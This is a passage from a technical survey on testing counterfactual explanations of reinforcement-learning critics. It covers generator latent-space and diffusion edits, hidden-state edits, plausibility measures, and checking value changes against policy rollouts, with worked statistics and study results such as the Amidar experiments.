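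*Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty* (2021) replaces density with a measure of uncertainty in the decoder's output. One version rejects any latent vector whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, such as the highest value on the training data. This should catch poorly decoded states more directly, but it has the same limitation, because decoder uncertainty can be low for a state where the critic's value estimate is wrong.

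### Editing the hidden state of an agent

An analyst can also edit the agent's internal numbers directly, without a separate generator. Many agents have a hidden state, a list of numbers that carries information from one step to the next. Editing it changes what the agent has retained about the past, but not the environment. In a world model, the hidden state represents the state of the environment, so editing it is closer to changing the environment's state itself.

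An obvious way to raise the value is to train a linear readout that predicts it from the hidden state, then push the hidden state in the direction that raises the readout. This can fail even when the readout is accurate. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and whenever the value rises by 1, the first rises by 1 and the second by 3. A readout that uses only the first number predicts the value perfectly on natural states. But pushing along its direction adds 1 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged, so an agent that chooses its actions from the second number will act as it did before.

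Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found this kind of gap in three language models acting as agents in small grid mazes and a simulated web shop. In 34% to 58% of maze states, a linear readout identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. Pushing the hidden state along the readout's direction, by an amount that should have produced the required change in the readout, had little effect on the model's choices.

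They then built edits from differences that occur naturally in the hidden state. For the mazes, they took pairs of observations that differed only in whether one cell was blocked, and recorded how the hidden state and the values of the moves differed. They fitted a linear map to these pairs to estimate the change in hidden state that normally accompanies a given change in value. Edits based on the map shifted the models' choices more consistently, mainly in later layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor edits from a map fitted to shuffled pairs reproduced the pattern.

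With these edits, the weakest model's success rate rose from 14% to 30% on 100 test mazes. Some of that gain may have come from the system replacing any move into a known wall or off the map with the best valid move according to the readout.

The same distinction applies to a generator's latent space. The gradient method of Yeh and colleagues follows the direction in which their predictor's output rises fastest, while interpolation follows the difference between two recorded states. This may partly explain why interpolation produced far fewer anomalies in StarCraft.

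### Whether the edit lasts

Editing a model's hidden state can change its next output without changing its later predictions. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) shifted the hidden states of IRIS, a world model for Atari games, along directions that encode the positions of the ball and paddle in Breakout. Larger shifts produced larger changes in the model's next prediction, with correlations of at least 0.96. But Zhang measured only the size of the change, not whether the predicted ball had moved to the intended place. Zhang also reports no comparison with random shifts of the same size, which might also have larger effects as they grow.

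Checking how an edit affects the agent's later behaviour is a stricter test. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), editing the hidden state of an agent in a box-pushing puzzle made it form and carry out a worse plan than it otherwise would have. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), an agent typically needed about 250 steps to settle into its learned behaviour, but only about 50 when given the hidden state from a run that had already settled. Scrambling the components of that state most closely linked to the behaviour brought the time back to about 250, even though the rest was intact.

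Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested whether a single small edit persists. Their world model has a hidden state of 192 numbers and predicts the motion of two colliding discs. The edit was meant to change one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity. The procedure has four steps:

1. For 1,024 training examples, run the model with the original and the altered velocity, and record the difference between the two hidden states.
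2. Find the few directions that account for most of these differences. Liu and Chen call the space they span a low-rank carrier.
3. Fit a linear map from the current positions and velocities and the requested change to an amount along each direction.
4. Add the resulting edit to the hidden state once, then let the model predict 12 further steps without any new observations.

The edits needed more than two directions, and four were enough. Liu and Chen then fixed the settings and trained three new models, two of which passed all the required tests. The third passed when the discs collided, but in cases without a collision only 71% of its edits met every criterion. Random edits of the same size failed on all three models.

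The edit was applied along the four directions, but after a single step, less than 3% of its measured effect remained within them. The rest had spread through the other hidden numbers, so an analyst who tracked only those four directions would wrongly conclude that the edit had faded.

Edits to position show why controls are necessary. In all three models that Liu and Chen used for development, the predicted paths passed the basic accuracy test after a position edit, but they also passed after a random edit and with no edit. The test was too easy for such small shifts, so it provided no evidence that the position edits worked.

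The main experiments used models trained on altered velocities as well as ordinary motion, which probably made it easier for the models to carry the edits forward. The experiments involved no rewards or value estimates, but the same design would suit a critic that takes a world model's hidden state as input. Suppose an edit is meant to place a goal with a reward of 1 five steps ahead, with a discount of 0.9. Straight after the edit, the value estimate should be 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. As the model predicts the agent walking towards the goal, the estimate should rise to 0.73 and then 0.81, and the predicted reward should arrive on the fifth step. If the estimate jumps to 0.66 and then drops back to its old level, the edit has changed the value readout but not the predicted future.

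## Keeping the altered state plausible

Searching a generator's latent space tends to give more plausible states than changing the state directly, even when the objective doesn't include plausibility. This is because of how the generator converts a latent step into a change of state. The search can still produce implausible states, so an analyst also needs to measure their plausibility.

### Why latent steps suppress implausible changes

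The generator's Jacobian, J, is a table of how fast each number in the state changes with each latent number. Let ∇V be the gradient of the value estimate with respect to the state. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the latent vector is Jᵀ∇V, so a gradient step of size η adds ηJᵀ∇V to the latent vector. The generator turns this into a change of state of roughly

ηJJᵀ∇V.

A step taken directly on the state would be η∇V. The generator's Jacobian appears twice in the latent version, so if the generator shrinks a direction by a factor of 100, the step in that direction shrinks by a factor of 10,000.

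Suppose a state consists of two numbers, whose standard deviations in recorded play are 1 and 0.01. A generator that produces such states from standard normal latent numbers has J = diag(1, 0.01), so one unit of the second latent number moves the second state number by only 0.01. Suppose also that the value gradient is (1, 10), so the critic is more sensitive to the second state number. The latent gradient is then (1, 0.1), and the state moves in the direction (1, 0.001).

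| | Step on the state | Step on the latent vector |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the change in state | (1, 10) | (1, 0.001) |
| Change that raises the estimate by 1 | (0.0099, 0.099) | (0.99, 0.00099) |
| Length of that change | 0.0995 | 0.99 |
| Same change in standard deviations | 0.01 and 9.9 | 0.99 and 0.1 |

The direct edit is about a tenth as long as the latent edit, but it moves the second number almost ten standard deviations from its starting value. The latent edit stays within one standard deviation on both numbers. A search for the shortest edit to the raw state would therefore return the less plausible result.

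This argument comes from Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*. Their main generator is a normalizing flow, a network that maps each state to exactly one latent vector and back without loss. They prove that if a flow fits the data well, its stretch in directions leading away from the data goes to zero as the data becomes thinner in those directions. They prove a similar result for autoencoders and GANs (generators trained against a discriminator), on the stronger assumption that the generator can produce all of the data. The proofs describe a limit and don't give the amount of suppression at a particular thickness. The formula also covers only one small step, and its errors can add up over hundreds of steps.

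In a simple test, the data lay along a helix in three dimensions, so the researchers could calculate exactly how far each search result was from the data. Across 1,000 successful searches of each kind, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 for steps on the input and 0.01 for steps on the latent vector.

A network that counts pedestrians in a shopping mall is closer to a critic than a classifier is, because it outputs a number instead of a class. When Dombrowski and colleagues changed pixels directly, the network marked heads where there were no people if the goal was to raise the count, and missed plainly visible people if the goal was to lower it. A second, separately trained network still located the real pedestrians correctly. Steps in latent space instead added pedestrians near dark areas and the edges of the picture, or replaced existing ones with floor tiles, and the two networks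 gave similar counts for these images.

Their measurements on photographs of faces also show that which edits count as smaller depends on the choice of distance. Edits made directly to the pixels had an average length of 2.8 in pixel space, compared with 19.1 for latent edits. In the flow's latent space, the pixel edits were longer, averaging 474 compared with 138 for latent edits.

However, J shrinks any direction in which the generator's output hardly varies, even when a change in that direction would be plausible. If an autoencoder barely draws the ball in Pong, its Jacobian is close to zero for moving the ball, and latent steps will rarely move it. The same can happen to an object that appears in few recorded frames. If a latent search never changes some object, the analyst should check that the generator can change it at all.

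### Crossing regions without data

A flow is a smooth, invertible map from a latent space that has no holes, so where the data has a hole, the flow can make the density low but not zero. In a game where a gate is either open or closed, latent vectors between those for the two cases may decode to a half-open gate.

Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, using points on a wavy sheet with a hole in the middle. The flow they trained represented the hole poorly, and gradient paths in its latent space went straight through it.

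Their remedy uses an autoencoder whose decoder outputs both a state and an uncertainty, which grows with distance from the latent vectors of the training data. They measure the cost of a latent move by how much it changes each output:

M = JᵀJ + JσᵀJσ,

where J is the Jacobian of the decoded state and Jσ is the Jacobian of the uncertainty. Each step then follows M⁻¹Jᵀ∇V, scaled to a fixed length. (They worked with classifiers, so their formula has a classification loss where this one has the value estimate.) Moves that sharply raise the uncertainty are expensive, so the path tends to go around a hole.

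The uncertainty term is essential. Without it, M in the earlier example is diag(1, 0.0001), which turns the latent gradient (1, 0.1) into (1, 1,000). The generator converts that into a change of state in the direction (1, 10), the implausible step that the latent search was meant to avoid. If the uncertainty adds 1 to the second entry of M, the change of state returns to about (1, 0.001). An analyst using this method should therefore check that the uncertainty rises away from the data. Pegios and colleagues note that the available ways of estimating it only work in latent spaces with few dimensions.

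One experiment compared the new method with ordinary latent steps on census records, using five latent numbers and a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. After 100 steps, the average distance to the nearest training record was 0.33 for ordinary steps and 0.06 for the new method. The new method changed the classifier's answer in 96% of cases, compared with 99% for ordinary steps. But adding a penalty for moving away from the original record cut the distance for ordinary steps to 0.13. On a set of credit records, the new method reduced the distance only from 0.026 to 0.021, and the success rate fell from 100% to 92%, so the case for the more complicated method depends on the data.

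### Generators that can draw adversarial detail

Latent steps give little protection when the generator can reproduce almost any fine detail. If J in the example were diag(1, 0.9), the state would move in the direction (1, 8.1), nearly the same as without a generator. This probably explains a result in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023), where a gradient search in the latent space of an autoencoder built for high-quality image generation made only imperceptible, adversarial changes.

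A powerful generator can also produce an image that looks normal but the model gets wrong, such as an ordinary cat that a classifier labels as a dog. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, blame this partly on how searches measure distance. Equal steps in latent space can cause very unequal changes in the image, and neither pixel differences nor the features of an ordinary network correspond well to what people see. Zaher and colleagues instead use the features of robust networks, which are trained to resist adversarial examples, and define the length of a path through latent space as the total change in these features along it.

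Their search starts with a path from the query image to a recorded image of the desired class. It first shortens the path as much as possible by adjusting the points in between. It then lets the far end move too and optimizes the whole path for both shortness and the desired class. At intervals, it finds the point nearest the query that has the desired class, makes that the new end of the path and continues. The table gives results for photographs of animals.

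| Search | Pixel distance | Robust-feature distance | Semantic margin | Class changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent steps with a pixel-distance penalty | 0.73 | 2.70 | −0.48 | 98% |
| Plain latent steps, as in Dombrowski and colleagues | 1.49 | 2.90 | −0.14 | 92% |
| Uncertainty-aware steps, as in Pegios and colleagues | 1.32 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 96% |
| Shortest path in robust features | 1.14 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 95% |

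The semantic margin is positive when robust features place the result among real images of the desired class. The search with the smallest pixel distance has the worst margin and the highest success rate, so neither its pixel distance nor its success rate would show that its edits are adversarial. Zaher and colleagues measured the robust-feature distance with a different network from the search's own. Even so, both the margin and the robust-feature distance favour a method that minimizes a similar quantity.

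To use this search on a critic, an analyst would replace the desired class with the required value estimate and start from a recorded state that already has that estimate. The robust features are harder to adapt, because a network trained on photographs may barely respond to a bullet three pixels wide, and a path that deletes the bullet would then count as short.

### Searching with a diffusion model

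Newer image methods use diffusion models, which learn from images with known amounts of added noise,

xₜ = √αₜ·x₀ + √(1 − αₜ)·ε,

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is random noise and αₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The network learns to predict ε from xₜ. Guidance steers the denoising with the gradient of another model. With a critic as that model, and following the general scheme that Farid and colleagues use for classifiers, it would work like this:

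1. Add noise to the query frame.
2. Predict the noise and subtract it to get a rough estimate of the clean frame.
3. Run the critic on this estimate, and compute the gradient of its distance from the requested value.
4. Shift the predicted noise according to that gradient, and according to a second gradient that keeps the frame close to the original.
5. Remove a little of the noise, then repeat from step 2 until none is left.

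The critic has to receive the clean estimate because it learned from clean frames, and its gradients on noisy ones may be adversarial. Its gradients on the clean estimate can still be adversarial. Farid and colleagues therefore compare the classifier's gradient, patch by patch, with the diffusion model's own direction toward the desired class, and discard patches where the two disagree. For a critic, this would require a diffusion model that can generate frames for a requested value. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) instead takes the gradient from a copy of the classifier trained to respond more smoothly. A smoother copy of the critic would be another surrogate, so the analyst would have to run the original critic on the final frame.

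The two methods of Ha and Bender are the closest match to a critic among these image methods, because they target a continuous output. They differ from guidance in that they repeatedly adjust an image or its latent vector, and use the diffusion model to turn each attempt into a realistic image. The pixel method works as follows:

1. Start with a copy of the original photograph.
2. Add a moderate amount of noise to the copy and remove it with the diffusion model. This filters out patterns that don't belong in a photograph.
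3. Predict the age from the filtered image and measure the squared error from the target age.
4. Trace the gradient back through the denoising to the copy's pixels, and change them slightly.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the prediction is within the tolerance.
6. Keep the areas that changed most, restore the original elsewhere, and use the diffusion model to blend the edges.

The last step comes after the prediction has met the target, so an analyst should check validity again afterwards.

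The latent method uses a diffusion autoencoder, which splits an image into a short vector for its overall content and a noise map for its fine detail. The search changes only the short vector, so it can't use the noise map to add adversarial detail. Each attempt is decoded in ten denoising steps.

Ha and Bender tested both methods on faces and on synthetic images of a red square against a plain background. For the synthetic images, the predicted number was the brightness of the red. Lower values are better in every row except the second.

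| Measure | Pixel method | Latent method |
|---|---|---|
| Faces: attributes changed, out of 40 | 2.68 | 3.61 |
| Faces: still recognized as the same person | 93.1% | 80.1% |
| Faces: disagreement with a second age predictor | 0.260 | 0.184 |
| Faces: difference from real images (FID) | 30.9 | 26.7 |
| Squares: unwanted change to the background | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| Squares: difference from real images (FID) | 38.1 | 121.9 |

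(FID compares two sets of images using the features of a pretrained network.)

On faces, the pixel method made sparser edits, mostly to skin texture, while the latent method made broader and more realistic ones. On the squares, the pixel method's edits were both sparser and more realistic. The latent method rebuilds the whole image, which erased the squares' faint background noise and in one case shifted the square slightly. Many game frames consist of small objects on a plain background, so they may be more like the squares than the faces. An analyst should compare both methods on the game being studied before assuming that latent edits will look better.

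Another option is to adjust the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues, 2026) extends the Jacobian argument to this case, proving that a small gradient step on the starting noise is equivalent to a gradient step along the surface the data lies on, apart from an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. In a protein-design task, the method put 91.3% of a protein's building blocks into the desired shape, compared with 63.3% for carefully tuned guidance. Proteins are very different from game frames, but the result is a reason to try this approach alongside guidance.

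### Measuring plausibility

No single measure covers everything people mean by a plausible state. The table gives examples of how five common measures can accept implausible states and reject plausible ones.

| Measure | Implausible state that can pass | Plausible state that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | A blank frame, which is easy to rebuild | A crowded frame with many small objects |
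| Likelihood under a generator | A frame with every small object missing | Any frame with unusual but genuine detail |
| Distance to recorded states | A chess position with one king deleted | A normal position with several pieces on new squares |
| Game rules | A legal position with pieces scattered at random | None, if the rules are complete |
| Reachability from the query state | A position after twenty senseless moves | An ordinary opening position, if the query is an endgame |

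Yeh and colleagues counted faulty StarCraft scenes using an anomaly score based on reconstruction error. Dombrowski and colleagues report a version that also accounts for the desired class, dividing the error of an autoencoder trained only on that class by the error of one trained only on the original class. A low ratio means the edited image resembles the desired class. For handwritten digits changed from 4 to 9, the average ratio was 2.25 before editing, 1.60 after pixel steps and 1.06 after latent steps. A version for critics could use one autoencoder for recorded states with high value estimates and another for those with low ones.

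Dombrowski and colleagues rejected a related measure of realism because it divides by the image's total brightness, so brighter images tend to score better whether or not they are more realistic.

Likelihood seems more principled, because a flow can calculate the probability density of any state. The poorly represented hole in the experiment by Pegios and colleagues shows that this density can be too high where there is no data. Even a perfectly accurate likelihood can mislead. Suppose a frame has 100 independent pixels, each black with a probability of 0.9 and white otherwise. A typical frame has about ten white pixels. The all-black frame is the most likely frame, about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular frame with ten white pixels, yet it comes up only 0.003% of the time. Ranking edited frames by likelihood would therefore favour removing objects. It is safer to check that an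 edited state's likelihood is neither unusually low nor unusually high compared with those of recorded states.

Distance to the nearest recorded state is easier to explain, but it has all the problems of the distance measure it uses. For example, a frame with the ball erased is very close to a real frame in pixel distance. The nearest recorded states can still be informative. Dombrowski and colleagues found the three real mall images closest to each edited image. The pedestrian counts in those real images were nearer to the target for latent edits than for pixel edits.

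Checking a state against the rules catches errors that a statistical measure may miss, if someone has written the rules down in full. *RACCER* counts a state in its dragon-shooting grid game as realistic if it contains an agent and a dragon, with trees and walls only in the middle column. In Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses an icy grid to a goal, the test is very easy to pass because a state needs only an agent and a goal.

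*RACCER* also measures reachability, defined as the number of actions leading from the query state to the counterfactual state. The score is scaled from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Huber and colleagues' image-translation method generates states without using actions, so the evaluation searches for each of its states in a tree of the game's possible continuations, up to 20 actions deep. A state that isn't in the tree gets the worst score, 1.

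In Frozen Lake, all of the image-translation method's states obeyed the rules, but they failed the reachability test, with an average score of 1.0. That score doesn't prove that the states were unreachable, because some may have been more than 20 actions away or in a part of the tree that the search didn't expand.

*RACCER*'s states score well, at 0.15 in Frozen Lake and 0.13 in the dragon game, because the method finds them by playing forward from the query. But it returned no state for about a quarter of the queries in the dragon game, although in 65% of those failures a well-trained agent would never have taken the requested action.

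Requiring that a state be reachable from the query is often stricter than necessary for examining a critic, as with the chess positions discussed earlier. It can also be too lenient, because it allows action sequences the agent would never choose. *RACCER* separately measures fidelity, which is how likely the agent's own policy is to take those actions. Fidelity is closer to the earlier distinction between on-policy and off-policy states, and it would be the better choice for finding states the critic probably saw in training.

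### Whose states the generator has seen

A generator reproduces the distribution of its training data, so "plausible" means plausible for whoever produced that data. If the generator learned from grandmaster games, it will rarely place a queen where the opponent can simply take it. A search may never find such a position, even if the critic would respond strongly to it. This also explains the missing collisions in the earlier pedestrian example.

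The data can also affect how well the generator works. When the image-translation method learned from a poorly trained agent instead of a fully trained one, the share of its states that obeyed the rules of the dragon game fell from 76% to 47%. *RACCER* attributes the method's difficulty to the randomness of such an agent's choices, which makes it hard to separate the states that go with each action.

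The mismatch described earlier, between the generator's data and the critic's, is just as important. Ha and Bender's latent method used a diffusion autoencoder trained on one collection of face photographs, an age predictor trained on a second, and test images from a third. Large pretrained generators, such as those Zeid and Bender use, allow a wider range of edits and probably increase this mismatch.

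A report on value counterfactuals should name the policy that produced the generator's training states. It should also give the number of episodes, the amount of random exploration, the starting positions and any filtering, and say whether the critic learned from the same states. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a type of edit is missing because of the critic or because of the generator's training states.

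### Plausible states that the critic misjudges

Staying close to the data removes only the errors that lie away from it. In the two-number example, the value gradient of (1, 10) could be the sum of the gradient of the true value under the policy, (0.2, 0), and the gradient of the critic error, (0.8, 10).

| Edit that raises the estimate by 1 | Change in true value | Change in critic error |
|---|---|---|
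| Step on the state | +0.002 | +0.998 |
| Step on the latent vector | +0.198 | +0.802 |

The latent step makes the real share of the change about 100 times larger, but four fifths of the change is still error. The first number varies freely in recorded play, so the edited state is ordinary and none of the plausibility measures would flag it.

The age predictor's response to added glasses, mentioned earlier, is an example of this. A person wearing glasses is a plausible subject, but putting on glasses doesn't make anyone older. The generator worked correctly, and the error is in the predictor.

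Comparing the model with a second one can reveal some of these errors. Ha and Bender trained a second age predictor with the same design, but retrained all of its layers so that it would be less likely to share the first one's weaknesses. The search brought the first predictor within 0.05 of the target, but the two predictors disagreed by an average of 0.184 on the latent method's images, which were the more realistic set. A large part of the requested change in age was therefore specific to the first predictor. Two critics trained on the same games may both have learned the same misleading pattern, so their agreement about an edited state is weaker evidence than it seems.

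## Checking a value change against actual returns

The most direct way to check whether an edit changed the agent's expected return is to run the policy from the original and edited states and add up the rewards from each. These rollouts estimate the true value under the policy without using the critic, so they can expose errors that plausibility measures miss.

### Running the test

The test needs a simulator that can start from any state, and it has five steps:

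1. Load the query state into the simulator and run the agent's own policy until the episode ends.
2. Add up the rewards, using the discount factor from the critic's training.
3. Repeat this many times and average the results to get the mean return.
4. Do the same from the counterfactual state.
5. Compare the change in mean return with the change in the value estimate.

If the value estimate and the actual returns change by different amounts, the difference is the change in the critic's error, within the uncertainty in the returns.

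The rollouts have to use the same rewards as the critic's training. Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent, for example, received a reward of 1 for any increase in score, however large, so its value estimates can't be compared with raw scores. The agent also has to choose its actions with the usual amount of randomness. If the agent has a memory, the contents of that memory must be consistent with the edited state.

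Some simulators make it easy to load an edited state. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rebuilt three Atari games so that a researcher can pause a game, export its state, edit it and resume. They warn that some edits don't last. Enemies in Amidar appear to follow a fixed timetable of positions, so a moved enemy jumps back to its scheduled place. Running the game for one step and reading the state again would reveal this.

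If the environment can't save its state, an analyst can rebuild it and replay the agent's recorded actions up to the chosen moment. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) does this for an agent that repairs computer networks. An hour of computing time produced 618 continuations from late in an episode but only 17.8 from the first three turns, because the agent had far more left to do after those early turns. Testing edits to late states therefore takes much less computing time.

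Running a simpler policy also takes less compute, but it measures that policy's returns instead of the trained agent's. *ProAct* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, estimates values from rollouts that choose actions at random, because running the language model would take too long. In Crafter, a random player would rarely mine a diamond even when standing next to one. Adding a diamond that is worth almost 1 to the trained agent would therefore barely change the random player's returns.

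### How many rollouts to run

The number of rollouts depends on how much the returns vary and how small a difference the analyst wants to detect. If returns from both states have a standard deviation of σ and the difference in true value is δ, the number needed from each state is about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test will find a difference 5% of the time when none exists. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a true difference of δ 80% of the time. For a difference of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, this gives 2 × 2.8² / 0.2² = 392 rollouts from each state. If a game is scored as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the standard deviation is 1 when the sides are evenly matched, and a difference of 0.2 is 10 percentage points of win probability.

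Running 392 rollouts per state is enough to detect a difference but not to measure it precisely, because the 95% interval for the difference extends about 0.14 either way. If the estimate falls by 0.3 and the measured mean return by 0.2, the true fall in mean return could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.34, so anywhere from a fifth to all of the change in the estimate could be real. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 either way would take about 3,070 rollouts per state.

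For the same reason, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the edit made no difference. If the mean return falls by 0.02, the interval runs from a fall of 0.16 to a rise of 0.12. This rules out a true fall of 0.3, but not one of 0.1.

Testing many edits requires more rollouts, because at the 5% significance level about one test in 20 will find a difference by chance when the edits have no effect. For 20 edits, dividing the 5% level by 20 corrects for this and raises the number of rollouts from 392 to about 747 per state.

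Published checks vary widely in how many rollouts they use. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) ran 2,048 rollouts for each of 256 state-action pairs to get reference values for simulated robots. The network-repair study ran four continuations per state. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails four times in a row 41% of the time, so four continuations can easily make a poor position look hopeless. If both the game and the agent are deterministic, a single rollout gives the exact value.

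### Using the same random seeds

A simulator generates chance events with a random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. If the analyst runs one rollout from each state with the same seed, the same chance events may occur in both, such as an enemy appearing at the same moment. Subtracting one return from the other then cancels some of the effect of those events.

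If the paired returns have correlation ρ and equal standard deviations, pairing multiplies the number of rollouts needed by 1 − ρ. The table gives the number of rollouts per state for a standard deviation of 1.

| True difference | Independent seeds | Shared seeds, ρ = 0.5 | Shared seeds, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98 | 49 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 196 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 785 | 157 |
| 0.05 | 6,279 | 3,140 | 628 |

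Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 when comparing two government policies in an economic simulation. Analysing 44 runs as independent gave a 95% interval from −0.097 to 0.018 for the effect on wealth inequality. Analysing them as pairs narrowed the interval to between −0.052 and −0.027, which excludes zero.

Each seed in that study covered a whole training run, and rollouts from a game may be less strongly correlated. Once an edit changes the agent's path, the same random numbers may affect different events. Sharma notes that pairing gives no benefit when the correlation is zero and makes the comparison less precise when it is negative. A pilot run of a few dozen pairs would show roughly how many rollouts an analyst can save by pairing.

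The two rollouts can also diverge if the agent and the environment share one random number generator, because an extra draw by either changes all the random numbers that follow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends giving each its own generator. Removing an enemy may also change how many numbers the environment draws, so it helps to give every enemy a separate generator too.

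### The Amidar study

In 2018, Witty and colleagues ran an early version of this test, comparing an agent's value estimates with its actual returns after small changes to the game Amidar. The player moves around a grid of 88 line segments and earns a reward the first time they cross each one. Five enemies patrol the grid, and touching one ends the episode.

They wrote their own version of the game, Intervenidar, so that they could edit its internal state. The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning. All the agents trained on the standard game began from the same starting position, so they could not have met any of the following edited versions of it in training. The researchers also trained a new agent on each altered game, and the last column gives the reward it collected there as a percentage of the baseline.

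| Edit | What changed | Reward of an agent trained with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Added segment | One new vertical segment in a random place | 94% |
| Random start | The player began on a random free tile, away from enemies | 90% |
| Filled segments | One to four segments counted as already crossed | 77% |
| Shifted enemy | One enemy began 1 to 20 steps further along its path | 74% |
| Removed enemies | One to four enemies were missing | 14% |

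They also tested off-policy states, produced by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions partway through a game, putting it into the middle of a game played by a different agent, or having it take over from one of four human players.

In the unaltered game, the critic's errors were small and about equally likely to be positive or negative. In the off-policy and unreachable states, the critic always overestimated. The researchers did not search for edits that would mislead the critic, so the selection effect described earlier can't explain the overestimates.

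The agent played worst after random starts and filled segments, often staying almost still and ending the episode without crossing any segments. In one example, filling one segment cut the reward to about a tenth. This removed only about 1% of the available segments and left the player slightly closer to completing the level, so it can hardly have made the game ten times harder.

The agents trained on the altered games support this. With filled segments, a newly trained agent still scored 77% of the baseline, so good play remained possible. A low score doesn't establish that an edit made the game inherently harder, because the new agent may have learned badly. The 14% in the last row probably reflects a failure of training, since removing enemies should make the game easier.

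Some of the consistent overestimation may reflect the agent's poor play instead of a misjudged position, because Q-learning aims to estimate the value of best play. Errors were also more likely to be positive than negative because the agent had specialized in the standard start. Most edits could only make its play worse, so a critic whose estimates did not change in response to them would overestimate.

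Witty and colleagues report that the critic's error was largest in the conditions where the agent collected the least reward. But in their chart, they divide each average error by the reward collected in the same condition. A low reward therefore makes the error look larger, which may account for some of the pattern.

An agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions, and so trained on more varied states, collected more reward than the standard agent in every test, and almost twice as much in the games with edited starts. Training for longer improved scores in the ordinary game but slightly worsened them in the altered ones.

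### What later studies repeated

Witty and colleagues published a journal version in 2021. Later work has confirmed that small changes can ruin an agent's play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made simpler versions of Atari games by editing the games' memory. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars.

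More than 120 people each practised one of 15 original games and then played an altered version. They improved in 13 of the games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep learning agents, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15. Like the retrained Amidar agents, the human scores show that the altered games were not harder in general.

This study is a wider test than the one on Amidar, but it doesn't replicate it, because many of the changes alter the game's rules as well as its state, and the study measured scores rather than value estimates. The evidence that agents consistently overestimate value after edits like those in Amidar therefore still comes mainly from one game and one type of agent.

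### Reading the result

The table uses made-up numbers to show several combinations of changes in the estimate and in mean return. It also lists the change in value under best play, to distinguish returns that fall because the position is worse from returns that fall because the agent plays worse.

| Change in estimate | Change in mean return | Change under best play | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
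| −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | The edit made a real strategic difference, and the critic predicted it |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 | Only the critic's error changed |
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | The edit made a real difference, but the critic missed it |
| −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | The critic had the direction wrong |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | The agent plays the new state badly, and the critic predicted it |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | The agent plays the new state badly, and the critic missed it |

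The last two rows are policy failures, in which the agent's return falls although a better player would do just as well as before. The filled segment in Amidar is probably an example. An analyst who looked only at the agent's returns might conclude that an open segment is very valuable, when the edit had just made the agent play worse.

Low returns indicate a policy failure only if a better policy could have earned more. When Tosch and colleagues launched the ball horizontally in Breakout, their agent scored nothing, but no player could have scored, because the ball bounced from side to side forever without reaching the paddle or the bricks. When they launched it vertically, the agent sometimes kept hitting it straight up and down without making progress. That was a policy failure, because a better player could have changed the ball's angle.

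Recent comparisons of critics with rollouts suggest that critics often miss real changes in value. These studies use language models, where the state is the text so far and the reward comes only at the end. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled continuations from points within a model's solutions to mathematics problems. The success rate often changed sharply between points while the critic's estimate barely changed, and sometimes the estimate moved in the wrong direction. The same flattening appeared in Frozen Lake and was stronger on larger grids.

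They trace part of the problem to the training target. Every step of a solution has the same target, the final reward R. For a solution with T steps and estimates v₁ to v_T, whose average is v̄, the average squared error is

(1/T) Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(vₜ − v̄)².

The second term penalizes any variation in the estimates within a solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because with enough varied data and a flexible enough network, the true values would still minimize the error. But training the critic on only a few widely spaced steps per solution reduced its error by 11% to 36%, depending on the point in the solution. An edit that barely changes the estimate may therefore still greatly change the agent's actual return.

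A critic that compares whole attempts well can also be poor at detecting small changes. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, ran 256 continuations from each state they tested. Near the end of a solution, a standard PPO critic gave successful attempts higher estimates than failed ones about 78% of the time. But for the two kinds of step that made up about 90% of all reasoning steps, changes in its estimate barely correlated with changes in the sampled success rate. Sampling noise may explain part of this weak correlation, since the difference between two success rates can have a standard error of up to 0.044.

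Larger changes in the estimate are more trustworthy. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of actions taken from the same state in a text game about household tasks. The critic ranked the resulting states correctly in 57% of 195 pairs. Accuracy was 53% for the half of pairs with the smallest gaps between estimates and 71% for the quarter with the largest. This difference in accuracy is a good reason for a counterfactual search to require a minimum change in the estimate.

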